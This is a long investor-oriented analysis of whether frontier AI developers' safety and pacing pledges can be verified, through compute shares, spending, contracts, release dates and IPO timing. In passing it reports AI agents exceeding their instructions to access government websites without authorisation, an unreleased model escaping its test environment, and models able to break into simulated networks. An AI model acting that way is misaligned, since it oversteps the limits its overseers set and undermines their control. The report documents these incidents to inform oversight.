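The banking study also relied on a comparison with banks that had made no promise. Nearly every leading American AI developer has signed some pledge, so there are few companies to use for a similar comparison. Investors can still compare a single company's promises with each other by recording each one's wording, date and trigger, and whether the company changed the promise before it was triggered.

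## What spending does and does not reveal about safety

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company said in its amended S-1 that the main causes were $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts and the charge for matching employees' donations. Investors therefore know what Anthropic paid for short-term computing, but US accounting rules do not require a company to report what it paid to make its models safe.

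### What the accounts separate

A listed US company reports its total spending on research and development, usually in a single line. That total includes researchers' pay and the computing they use for experiments and training. It covers both an engineer who makes a model better at writing code and a colleague who tests whether it lies to users, so it doesn't show how much went to safety. The company usually includes the cost of running models for paying customers in its cost of revenue. It expenses capital spending over several years as depreciation and discloses contracts for future computing in the notes to its financial statements.

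A new accounting rule will make listed companies break their expense lines down further into categories such as employees' pay and depreciation, starting with their annual reports for 2027. These categories group costs by type rather than by purpose, so an investor could read them all without learning how much of the pay went to people working on safety.

Alphabet has published accounts for far longer than Anthropic but discloses no more about its spending on safety. In 2025 it spent about $61 billion on research and development and about $91 billion on capex. It groups the cost of developing its general AI models with other shared costs under "Alphabet-level activities", so investors cannot see Google DeepMind's budget, let alone how much of it pays for safety work.

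OpenAI's shares are not listed, but its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Outsiders could work out Microsoft's share because the money went to one company, but they can't identify spending on safety research this way because it has no single supplier.

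Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents chip-based estimates of how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running a finished model). An investor can use such estimates to check a company's total, but only people inside the company can see the split between safety research and other research.

### The figures companies have volunteered

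On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026)). This is probably the best figure any frontier developer has given, but it covers one week, two months before the slowdown pledges, and Anthropic itself decided which work counted. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it expected its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, and that embedded evaluators would monitor such measures. A year of these figures, checked by outsiders, would be much more informative than this first one.

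The 6% is also a share of research computing, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. An invented example from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, shows how much this matters. They imagine a company that uses 64% of all its computing for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers. If the other research is all safety work, the company could truthfully report any of these:

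- 4% of all computing goes to safety research.
- 6% of research computing goes to safety research (4 ÷ 68).
- 8% of all computing goes to safety, counting the classifiers.

In their second example the company has slowed down. Capabilities research now takes 19% of the computing and safety research takes 11%, so the safety share of research computing is 11 ÷ 30, or about 37%. That is six times the earlier share, although the computing used for safety research has less than tripled. The ratio rose mostly because the company cut capabilities research. An investor who cares about pacing would welcome this, but one who used the ratio to judge how much safety research the company does would overestimate the increase.

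Figures for staff and money are worse. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that roughly 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, but he had to add up estimates for individual organisations. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it called AI resilience. It did not say how much each would receive or by when, so the sum cannot be treated as a safety budget.

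### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing

OpenAI made the best-known numerical pledge on safety spending on 5 July 2023, when it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to superalignment, meaning the control of AI systems much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead a new team working on the problem.

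Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman replied to Leike's criticism in general terms, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do.

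That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that it had always meant this for safety work across the company rather than for a single team. He did not say how much it had used so far.

Kwon's version differs from the original in more than the name of the team. In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing it had "secured to date", which is a fixed amount. A fifth of its "computing resources" could mean a share of everything it acquired later, which would be a much larger promise. Suppose that OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and that its fleet tripled every year. Over four years it would have

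100,000 + 300,000 + 900,000 + 2,700,000 = 4 million chip-years.

A fifth of the original fleet, used for all four years, is 80,000 chip-years, or 2% of that total. A fifth of the growing fleet is 800,000 chip-years. The chip numbers are invented, but the gap between the two readings is bound to be large when computing grows quickly.

The timing was vague too. One of *Fortune*'s sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the end. If the commitment allowed for very little until the end, a team that had received almost nothing by May 2024 could not show that OpenAI had broken it, because the four years run until July 2027.

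The definition changed most, from superalignment, a narrow research problem, to "safety efforts" across a company, which can include content filters, tests before a release and the classifiers that run whenever a customer uses a model. OpenAI may have comfortably met the commitment under the broad definition while giving superalignment too few resources, which would fit both Leike's complaint and Kwon's letter.

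The reports from 2024 are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the superalignment team what its members thought it had promised, but much weaker evidence about the company's safety work as a whole. OpenAI could show whether it is keeping the promise by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that it has since used for alignment research. Otherwise, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it kept the promise when the four years end.

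### When a bigger budget means less than it seems

Some safety research also makes the product better. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. The method then helped to make ChatGPT a success. An accountant could defend booking that work as either safety or product development, and a company that wanted to impress investors with its safety spending would have a reason to book it as safety.

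Larsen and Dean would settle such cases by counting any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than miss capabilities research. They point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. A strict definition makes sense for enforcing a slowdown, but an investor who used it to measure safety effort would miss useful research, including much of the work on human feedback.

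Judging companies by spending can also undervalue safety work that needs little computing. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing does not represent the whole effort, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. A few researchers at one company who find a way to detect deception with a small number of chips may do more for safety than a team at another company that uses thousands. If the second company reports the larger share, an investor who ranks the two by computing will put them in the wrong order.

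What the company gives up to do this work also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, when the lab takes extra safety computing from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. When it takes the computing from capabilities research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. Two companies could therefore announce the same increase in safety computing even though only one of them is delaying new capabilities.

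Timing matters in Gan's model as well. He considers safety research that draws on customers' computing and comes early in the period. Under his baseline assumptions, it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic case and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. Those results depend on how quickly research makes models safer, which Gan had to assume. But they illustrate why an annual total can mislead, since the same amount of computing does less good if it is used after dangerous models have arrived.

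Spending is an input, while results are closer to what investors want to know. Anthropic's first *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists results, including more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found in widely used software with Claude's help. But this result also advertises a product that Anthropic sells, and it does not show whether the model itself is under control.

### How companies would game the measure

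If investors rewarded safety budgets, companies could relabel existing costs as safety spending. China, for example, offered large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold, and *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) estimates that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending those firms reported. Relabelling would be harder for investors in AI companies to detect, because they can't inspect the books as the tax authority could, and safety spending, unlike research spending, has no legal definition.

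A developer could raise its reported share of computing power devoted to safety without lying. It could publish figures for a week when a large training run had just ended, or book time on idle chips for safety experiments shortly before the reporting date, though that might be a sensible use of the chips.

Several researchers have proposed audits to make this harder. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe on their project website how this might work. A company would log each job, the chips used and the person responsible, then sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement. It would publish its totals and describe perhaps 30 projects that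 it had labelled as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with the odds weighted by how much computing each used.

Such a sample would catch large abuses more reliably than small ones. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the supposedly non-capabilities computing, the chance that at least one would appear among the 30 is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If they used 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. Someone would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, and a skilled writer could make that difficult.

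Dean and Larsen were most worried about companies that misclassify capabilities work or run it on outside computing that never enters the log. They noted that both could happen without deliberate deception. They thought better auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. That would probably be accurate enough to enforce a cap on capabilities research, which takes most of the computing in their first example. It would be less useful for measuring safety research, because the error could be as large as the share Anthropic reported.

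Their suggestion about where to publish the figures may help more. A company would first put them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in its financial disclosures, so false figures would carry legal consequences.

### Computing contracts before and after the slowdown pledges

Computing contracts are far larger than safety budgets and more public. Rijo describes Anthropic's commitments of about $895.4 billion as spending over the next two decades, which would average about $45 billion a year. Critics of the slowdown pledge could reasonably ask why a company that wants to slow down needs so much computing.

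Anthropic signed several of its largest contracts well before Amodei's essay of 12 September. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists three:

- In April 2026 Anthropic committed itself to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.
- Also in April, it arranged for Google and the chip designer Broadcom to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027 to 2031.
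- Its contract with SpaceX, disclosed in May, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

Those contracts predate Anthropic's pledge, so they cannot show that the company broke it. The evidence from after 12 September is more limited. Anthropic put its commitment to Google's cloud at $114.5 billion in the S-1 of 26 October and at $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later. The $6.8 billion increase suggests that the company kept adding capacity after the essay, although it could also reflect a new estimate for an old contract.

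Outsiders cannot divide the $895.4 billion in the same way, because Anthropic combined what it owed on 30 September with what it signed in the following weeks. Mowshowitz had put the commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the original S-1. Anthropic had left the total blank in that version, so the difference of about $95 billion does not measure new contracts.

Even a contract signed in October would not necessarily conflict with a slowdown. The same chips can often train a new model or run an existing one for customers. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that paces itself, the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Such a company could use all the computing it had contracted for and still develop new capabilities more slowly. Anthropic's stated plans are less reassuring than the contracts. Mowshowitz interpreted the core of its business plan as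 recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and noted its claim that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve this.

Slowing down would not reduce what Anthropic owes under most of these contracts, and Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The Broadcom notes cover rent on chips, and their 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, which would double the debt in about eight years. If a slowdown reduced Anthropic's revenue, the company might also lose funding while that debt kept growing.

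The contracts therefore help investors predict what Anthropic will do, because they make the pledge more expensive to keep. But they are poor evidence of whether Amodei meant it, since a sincere company that expected to serve many more customers would have signed much the same contracts.

A change of plan should affect short-term contracts sooner than long-term ones. Anthropic said that its short-term computing cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, so a company that had decided to train less would probably drop it first. Anthropic could also leave the SpaceX contract by paying about three months' fees, or $3.75 billion. But it would want to drop expensive rentals anyway once cheaper long-term capacity became available. Dropping them would be stronger evidence of a decision to train less if Anthropic's total computing for research fell at the same time.

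The capex guidance that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta give with their quarterly results is less closely connected to the pledges. Of the four executives who endorsed a slower pace in September, only Hassabis works for one of these companies, and he does not set Alphabet's budget. The companies order data centres years ahead, and much of the capacity serves search, advertising and cloud customers not involved in frontier training. A change in guidance within weeks of the pledges would more likely reflect demand, construction delays or chip prices than a decision about safety.

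### Money for and against regulation

Political spending is easier to interpret than a research budget because it usually supports one side of an issue. It is also small enough that neither competition nor a shortage of money explains a frontier developer's choices.

The super PAC Leading the Future, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national AI policy and opposes a patchwork of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, and Leading the Future's filings list the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna as donors. The Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025.

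Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. As a non-profit advocacy group, Public First Action does not generally have to name its donors, so investors know about this gift because Anthropic chose to publicise it. That month, Meta was reported to be putting $65 million into groups that back candidates friendly to the AI industry.

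Lobbying reports cover more companies but are less informative. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported roughly $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta reported about $26 million. Companies have to list the bills they discussed with officials but not whether they supported them. To find out a company's position, an investor has to look for its letters to legislators, public testimony or proposed amendments.

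These donations are reasonable evidence of which laws the donors want, but weaker evidence of how carefully a company tests its models. The Brockmans gave their own money, and a person may sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. Anthropic's $20 million equals less than three hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even an insincere Anthropic might have made the gift, because an established company can gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive to follow. A company's opposition to a modest testing or disclosure law is harder to reconcile with its safety commitments, particularly if it has already promised to do what the law requires.

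### The founders' promise to give away 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares. In an announcement of 18 October, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the company says they made the pledge when they founded it. The pledge might reassure investors who worry that personal wealth will push the founders to release models too soon.

*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' shares at about $99 billion at the last private price. By the November listing, the pledge was worth $112 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) used that figure but stressed that the pledge's value depends on the share price. That value had grown by about $33 billion in less than a month, although the founders had not promised anything more.

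Anthropic described its founders' giving pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the pledges are not legally binding and that the founders have yet to decide when to give, how much to give at a time, or to whom. The company's Public Benefit Fund is more concrete because Anthropic has already put in 846.8 million shares, worth roughly $74 billion on 23 November.

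If the founders keep their word, they will have much less personal money at stake in each decision. Their shares were worth about $140 billion at the listing price, so a 10% fall would cost them $14 billion. If they planned to keep only a fifth, they would personally lose $2.8 billion, which is still a large sum, and the causes they hope to support would lose the other $11.2 billion. A founder who believes those causes will save many lives might want the shares to rise just as much as a greedy founder would.

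Giving the shares away also would not necessarily reduce the founders' power, because their control comes from the special share. Rijo found in the S-1's exhibits that Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The pledge also does not reserve anything for AI safety. It is better evidence of the founders' attitude to wealth than of when they would hold back a model.

Completed gifts would be much stronger evidence than the pledge, because a founder cannot take them back. Investors will be able to follow at least some of them, because directors and senior officers of listed US companies must report gifts of shares within two business days. This rule applies to both Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. But donors can receive large tax deductions and avoid tax on the shares' gains, so the gifts cost them less than the shares are worth.

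| What an investor can observe | What it could show | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research computing | How the company divides scarce chips | A loose definition, a convenient week or a cut in other research |
| Number of safety staff | How many people work on the problem | New job titles for existing staff |
| Total computing commitments | How expensive a slowdown would be | Capacity to serve more customers |
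| Cancelled short-term computing | Willingness to train less | Cheaper long-term capacity has arrived |
| Capex guidance | Expected demand for computing | Search, advertising and cloud customers |
| Political donations and lobbying | Which rules the company or its leaders want | Objections to one bill, or a wish to burden smaller rivals |
| Founders' completed gifts | Willingness to give up personal wealth | Tax benefits, reputation or causes unrelated to AI safety |

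## What the pace of model releases shows

A company cannot easily disguise when it launches a model, because launch dates are public, whereas it can relabel a salary as safety spending. A company that launches late also loses sales. Launch dates bear directly on the slower improvement in AI capabilities that the chief executives endorsed in September 2026. An investor can therefore compare the releases before Amodei's essay of 12 September with those after it.

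### How to measure pace

Investors can measure pace in at least four ways:

- Days between major releases. Someone has to decide which launches count as major. Anthropic launched four versions of its Opus model between 22 May 2025 and 5 February 2026, an average of 86 days apart.
- Capability gained per month, which is the rise in the best score on some common scale divided by the months it took.
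- Length of pre-release testing, from the day testers first get a near-final model to the day of its launch.
- Releases that a company delayed, restricted or withheld. Delays that a government imposed, like those of mid-2026, do not count as restraint.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A model's score can change between publications. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, while Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put it at 169. That difference equals about eleven weeks of progress at the usual rate, so it is safer to compare scores published together.

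The length of testing is the hardest of the four to find, because companies announce when they launch a model but seldom say when testers received it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days. The interval from 2026 with the clearest dates is the 63 days between Anthropic's restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview and its public release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) notes that this limited access let Anthropic see how people used the model. But this was a trial with real users, and its length does not show how long testers had before either launch.

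### Before and after 12 September

In the table, "by" marks a date when outsiders were already using or discussing a model, so the launch itself may have been earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5 |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Pauses frontier training |
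| By 12 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 21–27 September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By 30 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 10 November | SpaceX | Has yet to release Grok 4.8 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
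| By 19 November | Google | Releases Gemini 4 Carbon |
| By 26 November | Google | Releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces a pause in releases and a delay in training |

Some of the limits come from passing remarks. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, mentioned writing with Fable 5.1 on the day of Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz gave Astra's quality as one reason Anthropic struggled in the third quarter. The dates for Google's two models come from *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

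Anthropic did not launch models noticeably less often. Fable 5.2 came out 153 days after Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 between them, so the average gap was about 77 days, a little shorter than the 86 days for Opus. Only one of those gaps spans the pledge, too few to show a change. Counting the Opus models that Anthropic also launched in 2026 would make its gaps even shorter.

Capability rose faster than before. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, and the previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, so the best score on 12 September was 169 at most. The record therefore rose by at least 5 points in the 58 days to 9 November:

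5 ÷ 58 × 365 ≈ 31 points a year

That is more than twice the trend, but ending the measurement on the day of a record exaggerates the rate. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and did not raise the record much. The rate measured to 5 December is lower, at about 22 points a year. If no model beats 174, the average rate since the pledge will return to the trend on 20 January 2027 at the earliest.

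Acts of restraint became more common after the pledge, especially at OpenAI. In late September, the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company released the model's successor within 50 days.

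Amodei's essay cannot explain all of this. OpenAI had already paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Companies also had more reason to publicise a pause once they had endorsed slowing down, so part of the increase may reflect more announcements rather than more pauses.

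SpaceX shows the least sign of slowing down, although Musk was the first rival to endorse a slowdown. International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) that he expected Grok 5 to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The wait for Grok 4.8 is poor evidence of caution, because a company may also release a model late when it has trouble building it.

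### Why the comparison settles so little

A frontier model takes months to train, refine and test. The models that came out in November were probably in development before 12 September, so their launch dates mostly reflect earlier decisions. If a company changed its plans on the day of the essay, its releases might not show the change until 2027.

The trend also may not show what would have happened without the pledge. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If AI would otherwise have doubled the industry's progress to 28 points a year, an actual rate of 22 would be a slowdown, even though it is well above the old trend. The companies did not define a normal pace in their September pledges, so nobody can say which comparison they would accept.

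The companies can also answer that they offered pacing as a joint measure. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the S-1, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but "the rest needs to be across the industry". This defends Anthropic well against the charge that it broke its word by releasing Fable 5.2, but it also means that investors could learn almost nothing from the September pledge about when Fable 5.2 would appear.

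### How far the three steps have got

Anthropic has begun the first step. On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR could not restrain Anthropic because it had too few staff, some of its staff had close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The last objection still stands, but METR has since shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it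 plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. That conclusion appeared even though Anthropic could redact confidential details.

The second and third steps have barely started. The White House accord of 29 September covers audits and internal controls, not speed. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would let regulators block training as well as releases. On international coordination, he could point to a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

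### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic did more on its own than its S-1 had led Mowshowitz to expect. Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to safety and security work, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

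Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). At the usual rate of progress, six weeks adds about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index. That is less than the three-point change in Astra's score between editions, so an investor could not confirm the delay from the index alone.

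Outsiders also could not easily confirm that Anthropic gave anything up. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation and needed the same computers for the later stages of training. If so, a company indifferent to safety would have paused pretraining too. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is reassigning several senior capability researchers. These moves are better evidence of a sacrifice, because a natural break in training would not require them. Parekh adds that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could move those researchers back.

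### What withholding Mythos Preview cost

Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" to serve its mission. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company restricted in April because of its hacking ability, is an obvious case to check that claim against.

The safety explanation has outside support. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, says that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. Anthropic also added new safeguards before it opened up access with Fable 5. Some of them quietly downgraded certain requests, and Anthropic reversed course on the secrecy after criticism, Fortune (2026) reported.

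The commercial explanations, a shortage of computing power and a wish for publicity, are plausible too. The restriction lasted only nine weeks, all in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, but Anthropic did not make a painful sacrifice if it could more than double its revenue while withholding its best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was also lukewarm about Amodei's claim. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

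A company indifferent to safety might well have restricted Mythos Preview for nine weeks, but it would have been less likely to do so for a year while a rival sold a comparable model.

### OpenAI's "critical" models

OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for hacking, its highest risk level. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model rated "high", the level below. If a model is rated critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

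The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) supports the rating. Both models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody defended the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also turned off the safeguards that ordinary users face.

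OpenAI released both models, but that does not prove it broke its framework. The rule allows development to continue once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether they are adequate. The pauses in August and September look like the halt that the framework requires, but both followed incidents, and a company might pause after an incident regardless of its framework.

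It would help to know whether OpenAI adopted its safeguards for critical models before it resumed developing those models. If it resumed first, it broke the rule. OpenAI deserves some credit for rating its models "critical", since a company that wanted to avoid a halt had a strong incentive to rate them only "high".

### Models the public never sees

A more basic weakness of launch dates is that a company can stop releasing models while it keeps building them, and it can use its best unreleased model to help train the next one.

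Citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...*, Faisal (2026) lists the options that staff were discussing: keep such models for internal use, sell narrower products, or stop training stronger ones. If a company kept its models for internal use, releases would slow and then stop while development continued, and an investor who watched only launches would wrongly conclude that it had stopped training stronger models.

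Some of Anthropic's measures do apply to its internal use of its models. It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

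Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it began to improve itself. Six such waits would add 84 days. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

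A slowdown can even be part of a plan to win. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) inferred from Anthropic's conduct that it means to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead for safety research, and then finish the race. A company with that plan would release models quickly for years and then pause, much as Anthropic has. CA23 also expected the lead to be less than a month at that point. If that is right, a genuine six-week delay would more than use it up.

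To judge the pace of development, investors would need to know when a company starts training each model and how long its staff use it before the public can. Embedded evaluators could publish this information without revealing how the models work. For now, outsiders learn about internal models late. For example, METR's finding about the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, 113 days later.

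## What the timing of a stock market listing shows

Outsiders can see when a company sells shares to the public, even if it hides models it never releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted draft registration statements confidentially in June 2026, and both chief executives endorsed slower development on 12 September. OpenAI then chose to stay private, while Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and began trading on 19 November after the largest IPO ever.

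### The reasons each company gave

Altman explained OpenAI's decision in an interview with *Fortune* published the same day as Amodei's essay. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of what was happening with safety. He said OpenAI felt no pressure about it. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports him saying that the company had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how industry and governments could cooperate, and that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company".

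Anthropic said less about its timing. In its June notice that it had submitted its draft, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the submission gave it "the option to go public" and that the offering would depend on "market conditions and other factors". Securities rules tightly limit what such a notice may contain, so it means little that Anthropic's did not mention safety.

Amodei said at the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November that the listing put Anthropic in a stronger financial position, which "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that he also promised Anthropic would pace training and deploying its models for as long as it took to be confident they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

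That promise went further than the S-1, which Mowshowitz had read as making any slowdown depend on the whole industry. But Anthropic made the firmer promise in a speech, which shareholders would find harder to sue over than the S-1.

### What the delay cost OpenAI

A delay shows that a company is sincere only if an insincere company would lose more by delaying than it would gain from being believed. OpenAI postponed its share sale rather than cancelling it, so the cost is the difference between selling in 2026 and selling later. That cost could be large if the market falls before then, or negative if the shares fetch a higher price in 2027. Altman said he was happy to wait and felt no pressure to list, which suggests he thought the cost was low.

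OpenAI's private fundraising gives a rough idea of what the delay has cost so far. In late September the company was seeking $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). By 6 November it had received $11 billion and hoped for up to $9 billion more, at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The rest was still outstanding on 2 December (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*).

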